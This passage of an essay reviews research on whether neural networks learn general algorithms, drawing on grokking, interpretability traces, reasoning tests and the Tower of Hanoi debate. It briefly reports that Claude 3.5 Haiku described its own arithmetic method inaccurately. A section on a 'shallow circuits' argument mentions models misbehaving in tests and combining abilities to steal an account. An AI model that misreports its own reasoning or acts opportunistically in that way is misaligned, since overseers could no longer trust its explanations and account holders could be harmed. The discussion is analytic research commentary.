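Nobody has recovered Othello-GPT's whole computation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered the whole computation of a model trained on a simpler task, addition modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 7 gives 3, but with 113 hours instead of 12.

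A one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums soon got all of those right but still failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The trained network treats numbers as angles. For a few whole-number frequencies $k$, it represents $a$ by the sine and cosine of $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and it does the same for $b$. It then combines them with the school identity

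$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v,$$

where $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$, and with the matching identity for sines. Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are fixed weights. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With $k=1$ alone, the next number along would score 0.998, almost a tie. But the network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these had equal weights of 1, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbor about −2.

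This formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda, Chan and colleagues removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Performance improved slightly when they removed the others. These results are much better evidence than a high test score because they identify the procedure that produced the answers.

They also tracked how the procedure developed during training. The network first memorized the training sums, then gradually built the general method alongside the memorized answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only once a penalty on large parameters had removed the memorized part. Without the penalty, grokking did not occur. A test in the middle of training would have suggested that the network had only memorized the sums, although the general method was already forming.

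Other training settings lead to other methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes research in which networks learned an alternative called the "pizza" algorithm or ran several algorithms in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also notes that changing the settings can change the mechanism. So two networks that solve the same task perfectly may not solve it the same way.

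Researchers can also miss an algorithm that a network has learned. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, with no clear method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this impression to researchers' use of a mathematical tool that suits addition but not multiplication. Each nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. A tool suited to multiplication showed that the networks convert multiplication to addition in this way.

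These results support the broad account's central claim that fitting can find an exact procedure. They count against any version of the narrow account in which a network only blends the nearest stored answers. But the tests couldn't include a number above 112, so they don't show whether the procedure would extend to larger numbers. The network also trained on each sum in its training set thousands of times, whereas a language model trains on most texts far less often.

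### Good orbits without Newton's law

Planetary orbits are a useful test because two correct theories describe them. Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse. Newton explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. A network could predict orbits well using either theory, but only Newton's would help it calculate forces.

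Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force and used a search program to find a formula that matched its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple nearest-neighbor method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

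They also gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions in five orbits with about 2% of the force values, and asked them to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the models weren't told that the numbers were forces, so this tested whether they would recognize Newton's law unprompted, not whether they knew it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the original failure partly to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network started with no information about which bins were neighbors, and it never learned an accurate map of them in training. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own small errors.

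What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it could see. When it could see 100, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, explaining 99.8% of the variance, but explained only about 90% for the force. When it could see two, the probe explained 99.9% for the force and about 90% for the ellipse. We can see why from an approximate form of Newton's law for a planet of unit mass:

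$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{i-1} + \mathbf{F}(\mathbf{r}_i)\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the position at step $i$, $\mathbf{F}$ is the force and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps. The network has only two positions to work from, so it could hardly predict the next one without computing something like the force.

The network that saw 100 positions made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. It had learned a real regularity, which was more useful for its task than Newton's law. Its failure to find Newton's law therefore shows only that a network can predict well without learning the theory that transfers to other problems, not that it learned no theory at all. Liu and colleagues used simplified orbits and relied on probes, so they didn't establish that a network used the force or could apply it to a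 new task.

The narrow account and Ruthenis's position both predicted the poor transfer in the original experiment. The follow-up supports the broad account and gives it some of the content it usually lacks by identifying a design choice that changes which function training finds. These two studies and the Othello and arithmetic experiments don't bear on the agency account, because their networks had no actions to choose.

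### Chains of thought outside the training data

A chain of thought lets a model break a new problem into familiar steps, so it should help most when the problem as a whole is unfamiliar. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with strings of letters and two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the models had to write out the intermediate string before the answer.

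Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on three of the four pairs of operations. The models solved every problem that used a pair from training. On the fourth pair, both the reasoning and the answer were correct in 0.01% of cases. The models tended to write plausible steps and then give the answer for a similar pair. Models trained only on four-letter strings solved no problems with strings of three or five letters.

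The results were qualitatively the same for models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing language models on the same kind of problem. On unfamiliar combinations, LLaMA3-8B got 8.52% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. Of these experiments' results, this one best supports the narrow account, because the models knew both operations and a person who knew them could easily have combined them.

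Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of their view. If $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\Delta$ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems, on a scale from 0 to 1, then with high probability

$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + 2B\Delta + \text{a sampling term}.$$

For completely new problems, $\Delta$ is 1, so the right-hand side is at least $2B$, but the loss can never exceed $B$. The theorem is therefore compatible with perfect performance on new problems, and all the evidence for failure comes from the experiments.

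Some of the failures in those experiments were unavoidable. In one setting, every training problem used the 13-place shift twice, which restores the original string, so the correct answers were the same as if the task were to copy the input. The test then used the other operation, which did not appear in these models' training problems, so they could not have learned what it did.

The failure on the missing pair is harder to dismiss, but adding about 0.015% of data from the missing type was enough for the models to learn it quickly. A language model's training text contains a huge variety of instructions combined in different ways, so the model may already have learned to combine operations that it has never seen together. Fine-tuning a large model on a few rigid formats may also have taught it to stick to those formats. Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, complains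 that whether such reasoning is "really" reasoning is the least interesting question about it. A better question is how much varied data a model needs before it can combine operations freely, and these experiments provide an answer only for very narrow data.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

All of these networks learned by imitating examples. Recent language models also go through reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably.

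The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model solves an easy problem 20% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to about 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost always solve both at least once, while the trained model has only about a 23% chance of solving the hard one.

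In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the originals overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The originals were also already reasonably likely to produce the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

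The narrow account, on which a model can't go beyond what its training text taught it, predicts this result. But more attempts make a lucky guess more likely, especially when the answer is a single number. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found valid reasoning for most of them, so luck can't explain the whole effect.

Researchers at Nvidia replied a month later with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They argued that earlier studies had trained models too briefly and on too few kinds of problem. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original failed no matter how many attempts it got. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks, pass@k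 at high $k$ stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues would have expected.

Failing many attempts in a row doesn't prove that a model lacked an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 97% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Purpose-built tasks help because researchers can control what the model knew beforehand. In September 2025 Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues taught a language model a set of invented string operations one at a time, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for combining them. The model learned to combine operations in ways it had not practiced, including in longer sequences than any it had trained on. Imitation training on the same problems did not produce this ability.

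This result limits what we can infer from Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Their models, which learned by imitation, failed at a similar task, so the failure may come from the training method and not from chain of thought. The new result also supports the broad account and the view that models can acquire transferable skills. It doesn't establish a single general ability, because the model still had to know the individual operations first.

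A controlled study from December 2025, by Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue, suggests why the earlier results conflicted. They trained models on synthetic reasoning problems so that they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could solve when pretraining had left room for improvement and the new problems were hard but not out of reach. It added little on problems that pretraining had already covered well. Yang Yue's and Nvidia's results could therefore both be correct for the models and problems in each study.

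The distinction between reliability and ability also matters less as tasks get longer. A model that gets each of ten necessary steps right 10% of the time will complete the whole task about once in 10 billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 90% per step, the model will succeed about 35% of the time. It has learned no new step, but it can now complete a task that nobody would have seen it complete before. This may partly explain how trained reasoning models came to solve open mathematical problems.

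## Inspection of the computation inside large models

Researchers worked out the whole computation of a small network that only added numbers modulo 113. But a large language model uses the same parameters for poetry, law and arithmetic, so researchers usually study one behavior, or even one prompt, and look for the internal steps that produce the output.

### Probing, intervening and tracing

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first. To find out whether the model does something similar, a researcher could train a probe, the kind of small classifier that read the board out of Othello-GPT, to decode the state from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and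 Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far ahead, even though the model does no planning.

Researchers test whether a model uses some information by changing its activations and observing how the output changes, as they did with Othello-GPT. They can set an activation to zero (ablation), add a vector to it (steering), or replace it with the activation from a different prompt (patching).

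Tracing requires less of a guess about what to look for than probing or intervening does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second, more readable network to imitate part of Haiku. This second network has 30 million features, few of which are active on any one prompt, and many respond to something recognizable, such as Texas. The researchers calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered the activity of the others, drew the strongest links as a graph, and tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself.

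"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph of the model's internal features led from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it had only memorized the original sentence. But the graph also contained direct links from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku used a memorized association alongside the two-step inference.

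Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even the graphs for those prompts cover a small fraction of the computation and don't explain why Haiku attends to one earlier word rather than another. The examples therefore show that a mechanism exists in Haiku, but not how often Haiku uses it.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". By patching one component at a time in Llama3-8B, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the later layers work out the answer. These components alone preserved 96% of the model's performance. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to work out the answer.

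Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to some such rule and called the whole collection a "bag of heuristics". Roughly, the score of a possible answer $c$ to a problem with the numbers $a$ and $b$ is

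$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_i h_i(a,b)\, v_i(c),$$

where $h_i(a,b)$ is how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the two numbers and $v_i(c)$ is how much it raises or lowers $c$.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features detects that the numbers are near 36 and 60 and promotes answers near 92. Another detects that they end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. If each group added 2 points to every answer it promotes, 92 and 85 would get 2 points each, but 95 would get 4, the highest score. Together, the two groups give the exact sum whenever the rough estimate is off by less than 5, because only one number with the right last digit is that close to the estimate.

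When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace contained no such procedure. Haiku had probably learned to give this explanation from similar ones in its training text, so a model's description of its own method is weak evidence of what it did.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the heuristics cause the answers by removing the neurons that implement them. Removing the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer that matched the heuristics for a particular problem brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, with no other method taking over.

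The errors also look like those of a bag of heuristics. On average, more rules applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but their total support for the correct answer was weaker, which is not how column addition fails. However, Llama3-8B processes a number such as 226 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that process digits separately might use another method.

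### Why both camps cite the same pictures

Supporters of the narrow fitting account can point out that Haiku adds by combining a memorized table of one-digit sums with a rough guess. But the same features are also active in other contexts, which supporters of general intelligence can cite as evidence. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period starts at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The citation doesn't state an addition problem, so Haiku had to recognize that addition was needed, and the researchers don't know how it did.

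The graphs also can't show whether a model has a general algorithm. A joint review by researchers from five organizations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes them as "execution traces", which show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Column addition is a general method, but a trace of a child using it to add 36 and 59 would also include the memorized fact that 6 + 9 = 15. The readable network can also break up geometric patterns in the original. Another group found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but the graphs show lookup tables for the same task.

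The formula for the bag of heuristics shows how close the two descriptions can be. The exact method for modular addition scores each answer with a sum of cosines, and

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

Each term on the right is a response to $a$ and $b$ multiplied by an effect on $c$, as in the bag. A sum of many small contributions can therefore be an exact algorithm or a set of rough rules. It is an exact algorithm if the contributions follow one pattern for all the numbers in the algorithm's range. Llama3-8B's errors suggest that its contributions don't follow one pattern in this way.

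### Choosing a word in advance

A model that writes one token at a time might still prepare for a later one. Hanna and Ameisen count this as planning only if an internal representation of the later word causes the model to write it and also shapes the words that lead up to it.

Haiku met both conditions when it completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

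Smaller open models plan less. Hanna and Ameisen gave models from the Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because "accountant" follows. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly, and did worse when the researchers switched off its "accountant" features. In couplets, steering the larger models towards a new rhyme succeeded about 40% of the time. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original line did, so the models represented the rhyme in advance without writing the line to lead up to it.

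Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a clear case of information that a model holds but doesn't use. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a probe at the line break could predict the rhyming word. Patching in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models used the last word of the first line when choosing the rhyme. With probes alone, Ma and Rui might have credited all three models with a plan. The patching used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between models was large. Size alone doesn't explain it, since Llama is the biggest of the three.

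So training to predict the next token can produce some planning, as the broad fitting account allows. Hanna and Ameisen describe this planning as piecemeal. A model may learn to plan for "an accountant" but not for a couplet, because "an accountant" occurs more often and planning for it reduces the model's loss more. This counts against a single planning mechanism for every task.

### Maps, goals and renamed actions

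Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly. When the researchers kept only the three directions in which the activations varied most, the vectors for "above" and "below" in a late layer were within 12° of exactly opposite, and the vector for "above and left" was within 1° of the sum of the vectors for "above" and "left". In the full space the mismatches were 63° and 66°, so this geometry is only a small part of what the activations encode. The sentences also name the relation, so a probe could succeed by detecting the word "above", which makes this weaker evidence of a world model than recovering an Othello board from a list of moves. Tehenan and colleagues also steered the model along these directions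 and concluded that it uses them.

A network can also represent which moves are legal more clearly than it represents the position. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) describes models trained on valid sequences of moves in a block-stacking puzzle. Linear probes predicted almost perfectly whether the next move was valid and recovered most facts about the position, but had trouble recovering which block stood on which.

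In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goals inside OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, which they told to reach a marked square on a grid with walls. Before the model wrote its reasoning, a probe could place the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even on a 15×15 grid. After the reasoning, the model's internal map of the grid was harder to decode, but its next move was easier to decode, with accuracy rising from 42% to 66%. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues infer that many errors came from an imprecise internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the 58% is probably due to chance, because two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid.

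Patching a single layer from which the probes had decoded the map didn't change the model's moves, so it is uncertain whether the model used that information. The model also pursued the goal less single-mindedly than we would expect from the agency account. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The goal came from the prompt, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model has goals that persist between tasks.

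The best evidence that models build new representations while they reason comes from Kambhampati's block-stacking puzzles, in which his group gave the actions new names. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's QwQ-32B these puzzles with 15 sets of names, including one where "attack" meant "pick up". As the model reasoned, its activations for the same action under different names became more alike, until the similarity leveled off after about 7,000 tokens. The researchers then averaged these activations across names and added them at an early stage of the reasoning on other puzzles. Accuracy rose by up to 10 points for some names, but by less on average. In the later layers, adding the averaged activations worked better than adding random vectors.

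The averaged activations carried over to names that had nothing in common, so this is more than retrieval. But the names' usual meanings still interfered: accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the names, and was worst when they suggested another coherent subject, such as gardening. A solver that fully understood the abstract rules would have done about equally well whatever the names. QwQ's base model formed similar representations when given QwQ's reasoning, so the later training may have mainly taught QwQ to write enough text to use an ability it already had.

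### The shallow-circuits argument

An argument from early 2026 extends the bag-of-heuristics explanation to everything a language model does. On this view, the model is a giant lookup table that stores shallow circuits, or short computations, instead of answers. Its proponent wanted to explain why models had become so capable without turning into the ruthless optimizers that many people had expected.

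The argument is that a model can take only a limited number of sequential steps before each token, so training packs a vast number of circuits of only a few steps each into the same parameters. A fast parallel process selects the circuits that suit the input. The output of one circuit can be the input of another, so a model can chain them by writing text. But each token carries only about 10 bits, which is too little to keep track of an elaborate search. The model therefore tries one strategy after another, and when it misbehaves in a test, it is acting opportunistically rather than following a larger plan. If this is right, developers could make a model safe by training away its harmful circuits one at a time.

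The arithmetic results fit the first half of this argument, but the rhyme experiments undermine the 10-bit limit. At the line break, the text didn't contain the word "rabbit", but the plan to use it was in Haiku's activations, and the model could access it through attention when computing later words. The limit on depth still holds, because a result computed in one layer is available only to higher layers, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text.

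The conclusion about safety doesn't follow even if every circuit is shallow. Any computer program can be built from logic gates, and no single gate is harmful. A circuit that finds passwords and one that writes emails may each be useful, but a model could combine them to steal an account. The argument's proponent also admits they haven't worked out how long chains of thought affect the argument.

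### Which explanation the mixture favors

The inspected models combine memorized associations, rough rules and steps that they reuse in new settings. This is further evidence against the crudest narrow account, but it doesn't rule out Cunningham's lookup-table theory. A model that adds 6 to 9 inside a journal citation could be breaking a rare task into common ones, which that theory allows.

Large models contain a mixture of specialized and shared mechanisms, which gives little support to the idea that general intelligence comes from a single mechanism. Even within arithmetic, about 45% of the important neurons for each operation in Llama3-8B mattered only for that operation. But Haiku uses many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and it shares more features between languages than a smaller model does. People also rely on heuristics and have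 limited short-term memory, so a system made of many specialized mechanisms can still be generally intelligent. If general intelligence means the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, it depends less on the type of mechanism than on how well the system can recombine its parts.

I would expect a patchwork to recombine well in some fields and badly in others, which is close to what Ruthenis predicted.

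## Tests that change familiar problems

Researchers also test models by changing a familiar problem without making it harder, as in Kambhampati's block-stacking puzzles with renamed actions. A large drop in the score suggests that the model was relying on the familiar problem's resemblance to its training data. These tests don't require access to a model's parameters, so researchers can run them on the strongest commercial models as well as on small open ones.

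Addition in base 9 is a good example. The digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries once its total reaches nine. To add 27 and 35, we add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine plus three, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 is 6, so the answer is 63. This is the method children learn for base 10, with "ten" replaced by "nine". A model that falls back on memorized base-10 sums will answer 62.

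### Rare rules and improbable answers

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered 11 tasks in this way. Prompted to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but 38.6% in base 9. It mostly understood the instruction, because 90% of the time it could name the next number in base 9.

Without the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 scored 82.3% on base-8 sums and 23.4% on base-9 sums. Rarity explains this difference, since programmers use base 8 and base 9 is less common. Base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average than base-10 sums, but base-8 sums have more still, so the gap isn't due to difficulty.

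The same study contains evidence against the narrow fitting account. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose to 88.4%. There are 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so the examples could not have supplied the answers. GPT-4 either already had a procedure it wasn't using or learned one from the prompt. Models that did better on the ordinary tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones, and Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

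The result for chess was worse. When GPT-4 judged whether four-move openings were legal, it was right 87.8% of the time under the normal rules. With the knights and bishops swapped, it was right 53.6% of the time, where guessing would score 50%, even though it could correctly say where the swapped pieces started.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that training on next-word prediction would make a model's accuracy depend on how common the task is and how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text, even when only one answer is right. GPT-4 could multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but went wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. It also decoded a sentence whose letters had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet, a common cipher online. With a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer, it gave "Wait, we are not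 prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

The effect of the answer's probability is more telling because the task stays the same. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. If the coded text favors the correct word over a more common one by 20 to 1, but the more common word is 100 times as frequent in ordinary writing, a system that multiplies the two ratios will favor the wrong word by 5 to 1. Word frequency wouldn't affect a system that shifted every letter correctly, so GPT-4 can't have been doing that reliably.

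### School mathematics with new numbers

In October 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple applied the idea to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled in each template 50 times with new names and numbers. They then gave the resulting 50 versions of the 100-question test to 25 models.

Scores varied between versions by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance could produce this much variation. If a model has an 85% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 16 points apart.

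The comparison with the original questions is better evidence. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the originals than the middle of their scores on the altered versions, as we would expect if the originals had leaked into the training data. But all the models answered the same originals, so if those were slightly easier than the altered versions, every model would have benefited. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, scored only negligibly lower on the altered versions.

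Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy on such problems fell by over 65%, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did noticeably worse. This fits the narrow account, because school problems rarely include a number pupils don't need. But a pupil might also assume the number was there for a reason, so the test partly measures whether a model follows the conventions of school mathematics.

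Later models do better on tests of this kind, but they still do worse on unfamiliar versions of a problem than on familiar ones. This was true of QwQ-32B on the renamed block-stacking puzzles and of GPT-5 on the random chess positions.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known test of this kind made problems longer rather than more unusual. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. One short rule works for any number of disks: move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest to the target peg, then move the others on top of it.

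In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, another team at Apple, gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude solved nearly every five-disk puzzle, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks and soon scored close to zero. As the puzzles grew, the models first wrote longer chains of thought and then shorter ones, although they were well below their length limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

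Claude did even worse at River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. It could make about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that River Crossing puzzles of this size are scarce on the web, which is the narrow account's explanation. River Crossing also requires a search, whereas the Tower of Hanoi rule gives every next move.

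*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, made three objections. The original study had marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, which is impossible. Long lists of moves can exceed a model's output limit. Models that could not list the moves for large puzzles could write a short program that solved Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

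The objection that some River Crossing puzzles were impossible is correct, and the Apple team dropped them. But the models had already failed on puzzles with three pairs, so the finding doesn't depend on the impossible ones.

The output limit does little to explain the failures. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens, and Claude could write 64,000. Eight disks need only about 2,600. Lawsen concedes that the failures came well before the limit and suggests that models stopped early to save space, but that would not explain illegal moves. The revised Apple paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks and reports that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40.

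Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the same objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still struggled at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble from four disks on, often moving back and forth without progress. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, Gemini reliably handled 100 pairs with a four-seat boat but did badly with five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of crossings work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

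The objection about programs still holds, but it supports less than Lawsen claims. It shows that the models could state the rule. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are a standard exercise, so we would expect a model to be able to write one under the narrow account too. Lawsen also ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

A small, constant error rate explains much of the apparent collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which implies an error rate of about 0.67% per move if its errors were independent. At this rate it would solve 81% of five-disk puzzles, 43% with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. The fall is sudden because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. The Apple team argues against explanations of this kind because R1 still failed at eight disks when it always chose its most probable token. But its most probable token can be wrong, so removing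 the randomness doesn't remove the errors. A constant rate can't explain everything, however, because Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with ten.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows what happens when engineers deal with the error rate directly. They split a 20-disk puzzle into single moves, asked for each move several times, and accepted an answer once it was a set number of votes ahead. The system made over a million moves without an error. If each response is right 99% of the time, there is only one wrong alternative and errors are independent, then the chance that the wrong move gets four votes ahead first is

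$$\frac{0.01^4}{0.99^4 + 0.01^4} \approx 10^{-8},$$

which leaves about a 1% chance of any error in a million moves. But the engineers had already broken the problem into steps, so this result is about carrying out a plan, not finding one.

The Tower of Hanoi is one of the most familiar puzzles on the web, so models' failures on it aren't evidence that they fail because a puzzle is rare. The failures do show that these 2025 models could describe a rule they couldn't reliably follow for 200 moves. Sébastien Bubeck, who now works at OpenAI, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that a training quirk caused the failures and that models from GPT-5.5 on don't have the problem. He adds that it would be interesting to revisit the results, so his claim about newer models is an expectation that hasn't yet been tested in a published study.

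### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles so that resemblance to training data would not help. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle uses a different rule. The second version, from 2025, keeps the same format but uses harder rules.

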